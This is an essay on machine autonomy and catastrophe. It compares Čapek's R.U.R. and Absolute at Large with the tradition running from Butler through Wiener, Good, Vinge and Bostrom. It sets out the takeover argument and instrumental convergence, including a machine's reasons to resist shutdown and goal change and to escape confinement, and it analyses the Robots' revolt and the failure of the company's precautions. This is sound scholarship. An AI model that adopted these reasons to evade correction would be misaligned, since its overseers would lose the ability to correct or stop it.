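# Machine autonomy and catastrophe in Čapek, Lem and Eastern European thought

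## Two bodies of writing on machines and catastrophe

Between 1920 and the 1980s, several Czech, Polish, Ukrainian and Russian writers produced plays, novels, stories and essays about artificial workers and thinking machines that escape human control. The best known are Karel Čapek (1890–1938), the Czech playwright and journalist who introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), and Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the Polish writer who wrote the novel *Solaris* and *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long treatise on the future of technology. Soviet authors such as Anatoly Dneprov wrote stories about machines that copy themselves.

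A second body of writing on the same subject is mostly in English and mostly by mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers. It runs from a newspaper letter of 1863 to the present literature on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale. Both groups of writers asked how people could lose the ability to correct, stop or replace the artificial agents they had built and depended on, but they often gave different answers.

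### Prague, Moscow, Lwów

Čapek was 28 when Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, after three centuries of foreign rule over the Czechs. Illness had kept him out of the First World War, but the Czech novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, treats the war as the great shock of Čapek's life and the new republic as the other main influence on his work. Čapek hosted the country's leading intellectuals, including President Masaryk, at his house on Fridays, and he wrote for newspapers until he died. His plays and novels from these years repeatedly moved towards calamities that threatened the human race. Many of his friends took up the slogans of revolutionary Russia, but Čapek did not, because he doubted that new violence could repair the damage of the old and distrusted large plans for improving mankind. He could say so in print because the republic left its writers fairly free for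 most of its twenty years.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, with a 1948 book of that name. In Stalin's last years, Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked it as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and involvement in it could damage a career. A Soviet philosophical dictionary still carried the charge in 1954, a year after Stalin's death. In 1955, during the political relaxation under Khrushchev known as the Thaw, the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov defended cybernetics in the country's main philosophy journal. The Communist Party endorsed it in its new programme in 1961.

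Lem, the son of a wealthy Jewish doctor, grew up in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. Control of the city changed three times before he turned 23. The Soviet Union occupied it in 1939, and the new authorities barred Lem from the polytechnic because of his "bourgeois" origin. His father's connections got him a place to study medicine instead. The Germans took the city in 1941. Lem's family stayed out of the ghetto and survived on false papers, while he worked as a car mechanic and welder and occasionally stole munitions for the Polish resistance. The Soviet army returned in 1944.

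After the war Lem's family had to move to Kraków. He skipped his last medical examinations to avoid a career as an army doctor, and worked for two years as a research assistant at the Jagiellonian University. He finished a realistic novel, *Hospital of the Transfiguration*, in 1948, but the censors held it up until 1955. That struggle was one of his main reasons for turning to science fiction, which they watched less closely. The political opening of 1956 transformed his output. He published seventeen books in the next twelve years, including *Dialogs* (1957), his first work of philosophy, and in 1964 both *Summa Technologiae* and the novel *The Invincible*. He left Poland in 1982, under martial law, and returned in 1988.

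Konior argues in *Existential Technologies* that the region's brutal twentieth century sharpened Lem's understanding of agency and control. That seems plausible for someone whose studies, home and survival had depended on decisions by distant governments. But his biography doesn't fully explain his ideas. Many people lived through the same years and drew other lessons from them, and some of Lem's themes (evolution, feedback, the limits of prediction) came from an international scientific literature.

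### From Butler to Bostrom

The English-language line begins with Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. In June 1863, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he applied Darwin's new theory to clocks and steam engines. He reasoned that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, only faster. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. Butler feared dependence on machines, not a massacre. He thought machines would still need people to build and feed them, and would probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if this was impossible, people had already lost.

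The letter is partly a joke, and the last step of its argument is hasty. People cannot live without crops either, but hardly anyone concludes that crops govern them. A Victorian who could not do without steam engines in general could still stop or scrap any particular one. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of machines that evolve and reproduce, counts at least three authors who wrote about the idea at length in the two decades after 1860, so Butler was not quite alone.

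Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, brought the idea to radio in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people and at some stage to take control, and referred listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951. Turing thought people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he did not consider whether a machine might resist. Even if people succeeded, he thought, they ought to feel humbled as a species.

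Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained why the switch might not help even if the machine does not rebel. A checkers program could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Such a machine acts faster than people can follow, so they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. People act on feedback, and someone who lacks the information to act in time is as helpless as someone who lacks the strength. Wiener's example is an owner who sets a bottle factory to maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Wiener also compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and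 obedient. He thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) added the idea that most later writers start from. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good said little about how to ensure this. He was mostly in favour of building the machine. He opened the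 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he guessed its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain".

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", which is too strong. Each improvement could be harder than the last, and if difficulty grows faster than ability, the process slows down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher whose career has focused on the dangers of AI, opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and treated how much each gain in intelligence would contribute to further gains as an open problem.

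The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event a name and a date. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took up a word that John von Neumann had once used in conversation, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not followed up the most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge doubted each of the obvious safeguards:

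- A ban fails because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first.
- Confinement fails because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers has years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that would set it free.
- Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the rivals.

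The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these warnings into a field of study. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term "existential risk" for those that are both global and terminal. Their outcome would either destroy all "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Wars and depressions from which humanity can recover do not count, however terrible. A later paper, *Existential Risk*, specifies that the potential in question is for *desirable* future development. The 2002 wording is awkward to apply to stories in which the people die and their machines live on, because intelligent machines built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life too. But Bostrom also wrote that an existential risk imperils humankind as a whole, and on that reading human extinction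 counts even if the machines flourish.

"Existential Risks", Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper, lists "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity could end. In its example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom later devoted a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), to such cases. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that the fate of people could come to depend on machines in the same way, except that people get to make the first move. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell returned to Wiener's worry about purposes. He blamed the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, and proposed machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore have a reason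 to let people correct them.

### The standard takeover argument

These writers did not all hold the same view, but one can assemble from them the argument that most of the current literature either defends or attacks:

1. People will build machines that far surpass them in intelligence.
2. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. Most goals give a capable agent reason to gain power and keep it.
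4. When such a machine has the wrong goals, people's attempts to correct it fail.
5. So building such machines carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe.

The claim that machines will surpass people usually rests on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, though slower progress would also be enough. "Intelligence" has a narrow meaning here. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and moral insight.

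Bostrom's orthogonality thesis relies heavily on that narrow meaning of intelligence. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. A natural objection is that a clever enough mind would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

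The thesis is only about what is possible, so the argument also needs the unstated premise that builders will probably fail to give a machine the goals they intended. If they could reliably give it those goals, the possibility of a sand-counter would worry nobody. Wiener's point about incomplete instructions supports the premise, and so does Bostrom's remark that a simple goal is easier to build in than a human-like set of values. I. J. Good's proviso about docility is the same premise, left open. This premise is probably the weakest part of the argument as people usually state it, and much of the technical work on AI safety is an attempt to make it false.

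The claim about power rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same ones. A machine is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own life. It is also more likely to achieve the goal if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing it. More resources and better technology help as well. None of this requires ambition or fear, just as people, Bostrom notes, file tax returns without any drive to do so. He also hedges the thesis more than many who cite it. He applies it to "many" agents across a wide range of situations, and he lists cases in which an agent would rewrite its own goals,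 for example to make itself a more trustworthy partner. A reason to seek resources is also far from a reason to overthrow anyone, since whether takeover is the best means depends on how easily the machine could win and on what it could get by trade or obedience.

The English-language writers give several largely unrelated explanations for why correction fails. Bostrom argues that the machine resists because correction would stop it from reaching its goal. Wiener argues that people are too slow, Vinge that competition punishes whoever holds back, and Butler that people can no longer do without the machines. Only Bostrom's explanation requires a machine whose own aims conflict with its owners'. The others would apply even if the machines were quite obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops an explanation of this kind.

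Bostrom's conclusion in *Superintelligence* is weaker than popular versions suggest. Betz (2017) reconstructs the book's central thesis premise by premise in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. In this reconstruction, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Researchers still disagree widely about how likely that outcome is.

### How to get an argument out of a story

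Čapek and Lem rarely set out their arguments as numbered premises. Klíma, himself a novelist, warns that reducing a work of literature to a message or a philosophy always loses something. He does it with Čapek anyway because Čapek did it first, attaching some kind of theoretical commentary to almost everything he wrote. Lem went further and wrote whole treatises.

Wiener draws a mechanism for catastrophe from two stories about magic. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. In both stories, an agent carries out the words of a request without sharing the purpose behind them. The mechanism assumes that the agent takes instructions literally and that nobody can interfere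 in time. The apprentice could have prevented his disaster by learning the stopping spell before he started, but the man with the paw needed a way to say everything he cared about, which is much harder. None of this depends on magic, so Wiener can apply the same mechanism to a bottle factory.

The most useful question is what would have stopped the disaster, because the answer helps distinguish an argument from a series of unlucky events. If removing one villain or one careless engineer would prevent the catastrophe, the story shows only that villains and carelessness are dangerous. If several characters try sensible remedies and all of them fail for the same reason, the story probably rests on a general claim that readers can look for outside the book.

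Stories also contain unexamined assumptions. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too. Writers often give machines a desire for freedom, revenge or love in the same way, and a plot that depends on such a motive needs to explain how the machine acquired it. Good discussed one such motive, recalling a story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. He took this as an objection to his own theory and answered that even an egotistical machine could keep improving itself, by adding new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

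A story treated this way can show that a mechanism is coherent and needs fewer assumptions than one might have thought, but not that it is likely, because the author decides the outcome.

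## R.U.R. and the artificial workers who replace their makers

*R.U.R.* is a play about a company, Rossum's Universal Robots, that makes artificial workers so cheaply that the whole world comes to depend on them. The workers then rise up and kill every human being but one. Čapek (1920) labelled it a "collective drama" with an introductory comedy and three acts. It premiered in January 1921.

Čapek's Robots are made from a substitute for living tissue, not metal. The factory mixes this material in troughs, spins nerves and veins in a mill, makes digestive tubes by the kilometre, and puts the parts together on an assembly line, like cars. The finished Robots look like people, and the better ones last about twenty years. Čapek's brother Josef, a painter, suggested the word *roboti*. Karel later recalled asking him for a name after rejecting his own idea, *labori*, as too bookish. *Roboti* comes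 from *robota*, a Czech word for drudgery and for the unpaid work that serfs owed their lord.

Many English-speaking readers first met the play in Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). In a note at the front, "robot" is wrongly defined as the Czech word for "worker". The ordinary Czech word is *dělník*, which Čapek's characters use for the people whom the Robots put out of work. Their version is also shorter than the original, omits a Robot who matters to the plot, and adds several details. David Wyllie's modern translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) is much fuller. Some of the differences affect the answer to the play's main question, why the Robots revolt.

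### From an experiment to a manifesto

In the opening scene, Harry Domin, the company's general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, the story of the invention. In 1932 a physiologist named Rossum, working on a remote island, discovered a substance that behaves like living matter. He wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, so he set out to copy a human being down to the appendix and the tonsils. After ten years he had made a copy that lived for three days.

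His nephew, an engineer, thought this absurd. Young Rossum reasoned that playing the violin and going for walks don't help a man weave or add up figures, so he removed everything that did not serve work directly. When Domin asks Helena what kind of worker is best, she suggests an honest and devoted one. Domin says it is the cheapest, meaning the one with the fewest needs.

Busman, the commercial director, explains that a Robot costs $120 with its clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and that its labour costs three-quarters of a cent an hour. One Robot replaces two and a half workers. Factories must buy Robots or go bankrupt, and those that buy them dismiss their staff. Domin accepts that every worker in the world will lose his job. He thinks that within ten years goods will be so plentiful that nothing will have a price, and people will live only to perfect themselves. In Wyllie's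 translation he adds that "terrible things" may happen first. Only Alquist, the company's builder, objects, because he thinks there was some virtue in work and weariness.

Ten years later Helena is Domin's wife. Workers have risen against the Robots and smashed them. Selver and Playfair place this revolt in America, but the Czech text gives no country. People gave the Robots weapons to put down the risings, and the Robots killed a great many people. Governments then turned Robots into soldiers, and many wars followed. Helena reads in a newspaper that Robot soldiers in the Balkans have murdered more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and she points out that people gave those orders. Domin regards all this as a transition the company had foreseen.

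Once again, nobody anywhere has reported a birth in the past week. In Le Havre the Robots have founded their first organisation, and its manifesto soon reaches the island by mail boat. In it they declare man their enemy and an outlaw in the universe, and order all Robots to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work, because work must not stop. The Robots on the island storm Domin's house, and only Alquist survives.

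By this point the Robots are massacring humanity, and people have apparently also stopped having children. The massacre is faster, but if births have really stopped, people would die out within a lifetime even if every Robot stayed obedient. Alquist believes women will not bear children to men who have become superfluous. Dr Gall, the head of physiology, admits that nobody knows the reason and says it is as if Nature had taken offence.

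Human sterility is the weakest step in the play's argument. Birth rates might well fall in a world without work, but Čapek offers no mechanism that would take them to zero everywhere at once. The sterility does give him a way for humanity to die out without anyone rebelling, and in that respect he anticipates present-day writing on gradual disempowerment.

### Four explanations of the revolt

The directors, besieged in Helena's drawing room, spend much of their last hour arguing about who is to blame for the robots' revolt. The scene is in Act Three of the 1923 version and Act Two of the Czech version.

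Gall blames himself. Three years earlier he secretly began to alter the physiology of some Robots, chiefly their "irritability". He says they have stopped being machines, know their own strength and hate people. Helena interrupts to say that he did it because she begged him to. She pitied the Robots but also feared them, so the change was partly a safety measure. She thought they could not hate people so much if they were a little more human, but Domin answers that nobody hates man as much as man does.

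Robots do not all have the same influence, so Busman is wrong to dismiss Gall's confession just because Gall altered only a few hundred of them, or about one in every million. Radius, who leads the attack on the house, is one of those Gall altered. So is Damon, the best of them, who was bought by a firm in Le Havre, where the Robots first organise. In the last act of Wyllie's translation, Damon speaks for the Robots' world government. The 1923 version leaves Damon out and gives his part in the last act to Radius, so its audiences never saw the best evidence for Gall's explanation.

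Gall's change cannot be the whole cause of the revolt. Some Robots already resist in the opening scene, seven years before he started, and a few hundred irritable Robots could not have killed everyone without the help of millions of unaltered ones. Čapek never says why those millions joined in, but the manifesto is an order, and ordinary Robots carry out orders. They had slaughtered civilians in the Balkans when commanded to. A workforce built only to obey has no particular loyalty to whoever gives the orders, so a few Robots with wills of their own could have taken over the rest by commanding them. This is an inference, but it seems more plausible than millions of passionless workers all starting to hate at once.

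Busman blames the number of Robots. He says that a revolt was bound to come once they were stronger than people, and that nobody chose how many to make, because demand controls output. In Wyllie's translation, he compares each greedy little order to a pebble added to an avalanche. Only a line or two of this speech survives in the 1923 version.

Busman is right about the customers. A factory owner who refused to buy Robots went bankrupt, and a government that refused to buy Robot soldiers presumably risked losing its next war. In 1993 Vinge made much the same point about bans on automation. Busman is less convincing about his own company, because it is a monopoly. The directors hold both copies of Rossum's manuscript, which contains the secret of production, so no rival could have filled an order that Domin turned down. The directors do halt production when the news from Le Havre arrives,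 and they could have done so years before.

Gall says the public would have stoned anyone who tried to stop production. In Selver and Playfair's text he adds that the universities had petitioned for limits, that the shareholders rejected them, and that every government wanted more Robots for its army. These extra details would help Busman's case, but they are missing from both the Czech text and Wyllie's translation, so they are poor evidence of what Čapek meant.

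The Robots' numbers also explain only how they could win, not why they would fight. Nails and bobbins are numerous too, and Domin had once joked that it would be easier to start a revolt among them than among Robots.

Alquist accuses everyone, including himself. In the 1923 version he says they have destroyed mankind "for profit, for progress". In Wyllie's version he blames science, technology and magnificent ideas, and attacks the shareholders' dividends in an earlier speech. Domin replies that he never worked an hour for dividends. He says he hated poverty and degrading labour and wanted to turn all mankind into an aristocracy.

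Čapek gives no reason to doubt Domin's sincerity. Domin acted from something like philanthropy and Helena largely from pity, while according to Alquist, old Rossum cared only about his godless experiments and young Rossum only about millions. All four helped to bring about the same result, and purer motives would not have been enough to prevent it. Alquist's charge assigns responsibility fairly, but it is too broad to explain much about causes, since "progress" covers both cheap bread and Robot infantry.

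Gall also blames the European governments that taught Robots to fight, and the Robots support his view. When Alquist asks in the last act why they killed everyone, one of them answers, in Wyllie's translation, "You gave us weapons." Damon adds that to be like people one must kill and dominate, and tells Alquist to read the history books. The 1923 version has the remark about history but not the one about weapons. On this account, the Robots had the means to kill because governments armed and trained them, and the motive because human history gave them an example to imitate. Helena had even put Radius in charge of the library so that he could read everything.

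None of these explanations is sufficient alone, but they fit together quite well. Demand led to the production of huge numbers of Robots, governments armed them, and Gall's experiment gave them leaders who wanted to rule. The experiment would have been the easiest of these to prevent. Without it the Robots might have stayed obedient for longer, but human commanders were already using them to massacre civilians.

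### The precautions

The company relies mainly on its Robots wanting nothing. Missionaries and anarchists arrive on every ship, and Domin lets them all preach to the Robots, who remember every word and do nothing about it. But because the Robots feel no pain, they put their hands into machines and smash their heads, so Gall develops pain nerves for them, for what he calls industrial reasons. In the opening scene the typist Sulla, a Robot, is ready to go to the dissecting room and has no idea what dying means. In the last act of Wyllie's translation the Robots say that pain and horror have given them a soul, and Damon staggers away from his own dissection insisting that it is better to be alive. Bostrom derives a machine's interest in survival from its other goals, whereas Čapek's company deliberately starts to build that interest into its Robots to protect them from damage.

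Occasionally a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and grinds its teeth. The staff call this "Robot cramp", treat it as a manufacturing fault and send the Robot to the stamping mill, which crushes it. Helena thinks the cramp is the soul. Whoever is right, the company learns little about the cause by crushing the Robot, and it would miss any Robot that hated people but did not openly resist.

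Radius smashes statues, refuses to work and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. She writes a note to save him from the mill. In the 1923 version, Gall warns her that sparing Radius is dangerous and breaks a strict order, but in the Czech text he doesn't object. During the siege, Fabry, the technical director, aims at Radius, and Helena talks him out of firing.

Her mercy probably changes little, since the Robots of Le Havre have already organised by then, but it shows why the rule was fragile. Using the mill required people who were willing to destroy a Robot that could argue with them, and this became harder as Gall made his Robots more human.

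The directors wrongly take a punctual mail boat as proof that they are still in charge. After a week without post or telegrams, they see it approaching exactly on schedule and start to celebrate. Hallemeier, who runs the institute for Robot psychology, declares that if the timetable holds, so do human laws and the laws of the universe. But the boat carries only copies of the Robots' manifesto, and Fabry remarks that Robots are very keen on punctuality.

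One of the best arguments in R.U.R. doesn't depend on the Robots having souls or hating people. The directors took smooth service as a sign of human control, although Robots did nearly all the work. Once artificial agents run everything, smooth service is no evidence of human control, because the agents can keep everything running whoever commands them.

While the factory's managers are still celebrating, Domin reveals his plan to prevent another revolt by replacing the universal Robot with "National Robots". Each country will have its own factory, making Robots with their own colour and language, and people will teach them to hate Robots of every other make for life. The Robots' manifesto arrives minutes later, before anyone can carry out the plan.

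Making National Robots who hate each other would have addressed a real weakness, because the rebels could appeal to all the world's Robots as a single group. But National Robots would also have been national armies, and war was one of the ways the Robots got their weapons. The civilians whom Robot soldiers murdered in occupied territory in the Balkans would have been no safer between two Robot armies that hated each other.

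Domin's last resort is Rossum's manuscript, which explains how to make Robots. Robots cannot breed, so whoever has the manuscript controls whether they die out. The directors planned to sail away with it on the *Ultimus*, a gunboat Domin had ordered six months earlier, and dictate terms within a month, but the Robots seize the ship first. Busman then proposes trading the manuscript for safe passage. In the 1923 version he suggests shelling the factory as soon as they are at sea, and Domin refuses to break his word. Domin understands that if they honor the trade, people may never regain control of the Robots, but he agrees and goes to fetch the papers.

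Helena burned both copies of the formula that morning, hoping that children would be born again if the factory closed. Gall cannot reconstruct it from memory. Busman runs out to buy off the Robots with half a billion in cash, and dies when he touches the fence that Fabry has electrified to keep them out.

The manuscript was a poor safeguard even before Domin's wife burned it. He had hidden its importance from her, saying such matters were not for her, so she did not know she was destroying the company's defence. He had not told the Robots about it either. A threat deters only those who know of it, and Radius evidently does not, because as soon as he has won he orders Alquist to build houses for new Robots. The threat would also have worked too slowly, since the Robots would have felt the loss over twenty years, while people were dying that week. At best the manuscript could have saved the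 thirty or so people on the island.

### What dies out

The last act takes place in a laboratory, a year later according to the 1923 version. The Robots rule the world but cannot make more Robots, because the machines produce only lumps of bloody flesh. They still work, for longer hours than before, and no longer have room to store what they make. When Alquist asks whom it is for, they answer that it is for the next generation. In Selver and Playfair's text they add that eight million Robots have died that year and that none will be left within twenty years. Robot expeditions have searched the whole world for human beings and found none.

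The Robots order Alquist to rediscover the formula by cutting up live Robots, and he starts on one but cannot continue. Then he wakes to find two of Gall's Robots, Primus and a namesake of Helena, laughing together. He threatens each with dissection, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve. The 1923 version ends there, but in Wyllie's translation Alquist then reads from Genesis and proclaims that life will not perish.

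Alquist speaks only of "life", whereas the synopsis at the front of the 1923 edition describes mankind as "about to start afresh", which is true only if a Robot couple counts as mankind. It is also unclear whether the couple can have children. The Robots say that their makers left them unable to breed, and Gall had told Helena that the Robot named after her would never be a mother. Any children would be a miracle, and Alquist had said earlier that he was waiting for a miracle.

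Under a literal reading of Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, the existential catastrophe is the loss of the formula, not the massacre, and even losing the formula would not count if Primus and Helena have children. Most people would call the massacre the catastrophe, and Alquist, who weeps for the dead throughout the act, plainly agrees.

Čapek seems to think that what humanity's successors can love matters more than what they are made of. Radius's Robots have kept intelligence and industry going, and they fill warehouses with goods that nobody will use. Helena, at least, is no good for work, but she and Primus care about puppies, the sunrise and each other. If these two survive, it is harder to say that everything worth having has gone.

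### The Humanity League

Helena first comes to the island on behalf of the Humanity League, which has 200,000 members and wants to free the Robots. She insists that Sulla is a human girl, then mistakes the directors for Robots and urges them not to put up with their treatment. The comic scene shows that neither looks nor conversation can settle who has an inner life. Domin offers to have Sulla cut open to prove that she is a Robot, but this would only show what she is made of, not whether anything matters to her.

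The directors have a serious argument. Robots have no tastes, pleasures, hopes or fear of death, and Hallemeier asks what they would buy with their wages. If harming someone means setting back their interests, nobody can harm a being that has none. Helena can reply only that the company should make the Robots happier. Fabry offers to join the League because he dislikes damage to machines.

Hallemeier's argument about wages holds only while its premise is true, and the company is already working on changes that would make it false. Pain nerves would give a Robot an interest in avoiding injury. Gall's later alterations give some Robots wishes as well, yet the staff still send them to the mill, and nobody reconsiders the argument. A claim that artificial workers have no moral status applies only to a particular design, so it needs to be checked again whenever the design changes.

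The plot also gives the League's opponents some support. Helena gets Gall to make the Robots more human. She tells Radius that she wanted him to prove that Robots are people's equals, and he replies that he wants no master. Present-day counterparts of the League's opponents include Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who opposes treating AI systems as beings with their own welfare and argues that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person.

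Čapek's story supports the narrower point that concern for artificial workers can weaken control over them. But nobody in the play tries giving the robots wages and freedom, as the League asked. Radius gets a better brain and encouragement, but he remains company property and can still be sent to the mill. In any case, whether a being can suffer does not depend on whether the answer is convenient for its owners.

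### Labour, war and revolution

*R.U.R.* can also be read as having little to do with artificial beings. On this reading, the Robots represent ordinary workers as their employers would like them to be. Their name recalls serf labour, and young Rossum openly strips away the human qualities that work does not require, as a factory gradually does to its staff.

Čapek published the play two years after the First World War and three years after the Russian Revolution, and his Robots behave like revolutionaries of the time. They address the "Robots of the world", call their masters parasites, set up a Central Committee and spare Alquist because he works with his hands. The play's wars and massacres also had recent precedents. The 1923 version strengthens the resemblance by calling the rebels' organisation "International", but the Czech text calls it *rasová*, "racial", which counts slightly against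 this reading because it suggests a conflict between kinds of being more than between classes.

In an article for the London *Saturday Review* in July 1923, Čapek replied to a public discussion of *R.U.R.* and admitted that he had been much more interested in men than in Robots. In 1935, he protested in a Czech newspaper against the metal robots that had become popular by then. He said his own Robots had never been made of sheet metal and cogwheels, and he rejected with horror the idea that such machines could replace people, or could ever love or rebel.

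Čapek's 1923 article also contains an argument about loss of control, although *R.U.R.* is not a forecast about computers. He called part of his subject the "comedy of science", in which humans lose control of what they conceived. People who think they are in charge of an industry become subject to it because they cannot stop production without ruining thousands of lives.

This is close to Busman's avalanche. Like the explanations based on weapons and on obedience to whoever gives the orders, it would apply to steel or software as well as to living tissue. Gall's explanation is harder to transfer to machines because he produced hatred by altering living bodies, and Čapek denied that anyone could do the same with wires.

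## Runaway production and a secret explosive in Čapek's novels of the 1920s

The Robots of *R.U.R.* want to rule, but the play combines their revolt with other dangers, including cheap labour, the arms trade and an invention whose secret belongs to one company. Two later novels treat some of these dangers separately. *The Absolute at Large* (Čapek, 1922) depicts production that nobody can stop, though no hostile machine causes it. *Krakatit* (Čapek, 1925), which appeared in Czech in 1924, describes a new explosive and the people who compete for it.

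*The Absolute at Large* first appeared as a newspaper serial from September 1921 to October 1922, according to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Čapek, Karel*. Its tone is comic throughout, and some plot events are there mainly for the joke.

### The Karburator

The novel opens on New Year's Day 1943, during a coal crisis. The engineer Rudolf Marek has worked for twenty years on the complete combustion of matter. Ordinary burning leaves ash, gas and soot, which still hold nearly all the coal's energy. Marek's machine, the Karburator, breaks up the atoms and leaves no ash. He estimates that a kilogram of coal burnt this way would run a good-sized factory for several hundred hours.

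The destroyed matter does leave a residue, the Absolute. Marek has been reading Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher for whom matter is one aspect of God, and he reasons that if God is present in all matter, destroying the matter must set God free. The Absolute passes through walls. It makes people near a Karburator see visions, heal the sick and give away their money, and it makes nearby machines start to work by themselves.

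Marek knows about the first effect before he sells. He offers the Karburator to G. H. Bondy, the head of a large engineering company, because he can't bear to have it on his conscience and thinks Bondy's conscience is less sensitive. Bondy takes it and promises his directors a 150 per cent dividend, but he heats his own Karburator works with coal and refuses to tell them why.

Only Bishop Linda, whom Bondy has brought in as an expert on God, makes a serious proposal for a limit. The Church would manage a single Karburator, which would produce as little of the Absolute as possible, and nobody would build another. Bondy refuses because he has already arranged to make ten thousand within a year. Marek had hoped the authorities would ban his invention, but he is an atheist, and once a bishop objects to the machine he insists on producing it. The progressive parties likewise defend the Karburator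 because the clerical party attacks it, although hardly anyone knows what it does.

After the staff of one bank burn its money on a bonfire, Bondy forbids further sales to banks, but learns that all of them are already installing Karburators. He wonders whether to give up the whole business, but orders worth 23 million have come in that day, and he decides it can't be stopped. His next plan, which he regards as patriotic, is to stop selling at home and flood foreign competitors with Karburators, dropping them on England from airships if the English won't buy.

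Klíma traces the calamities in Čapek's fiction to uncontrolled Faustian desire, the wish to make the world conform to one's own idea. This fits Domin, and perhaps Marek in his years of research, but it does not explain how the Karburator spreads. Bondy wants to sell a profitable product, not remake the world, and he expects its side effect to fall mostly on other people.

### Mountains of tacks and empty shops

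One of the first complaints comes from a textile mill in Úpice, the town where Čapek grew up. The mill has replaced its boiler with a Karburator, and its looms have been weaving day and night for three weeks, with or without workers. The owners telegraph Bondy's company, asking it to take away the cloth, send raw material and stop the machines. The Absolute then spreads to another mill, which has no raw material left. The staff panic and throw rags, straw and earth into the machines, which turn them into kilometres of towels and calico.

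Čapek describes the consequences in most detail for a tack factory. The Absolute learns the whole process in a day. When the iron runs out, more iron rises from the ground and forces its way into the machines. The tacks pile up in the yard, break down the fences and block the street. The Absolute also overproduces whatever else the machines it occupies were built to make, including cloth, sugar, paper, tyres, boards, fertiliser and banknotes.

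Shortage follows from this surplus in several steps:

1. The goods cost nothing to make and there is no end to them, so they lose their price.
2. Since nobody can profit by moving them, they stay beside the machines.
3. The Absolute has converted the shopkeepers, who give away their stock and do not replace it.
4. The mints pour out money as fast as the factories pour out tacks, so money no longer buys anything.
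5. Officials who could have organised transport spend a fortnight in prayer. They then work day and night, and produce so many decrees that lorries have to cart them to the river.

In the end, huge piles of tacks sit in one place while shops a few kilometres away have none. The cities begin to starve. Farmers use few Karburators and have stayed level-headed, so they go on selling food, charging a gold watch for a kilo of potatoes. The narrator ironically praises them for saving the world by charging such high prices.

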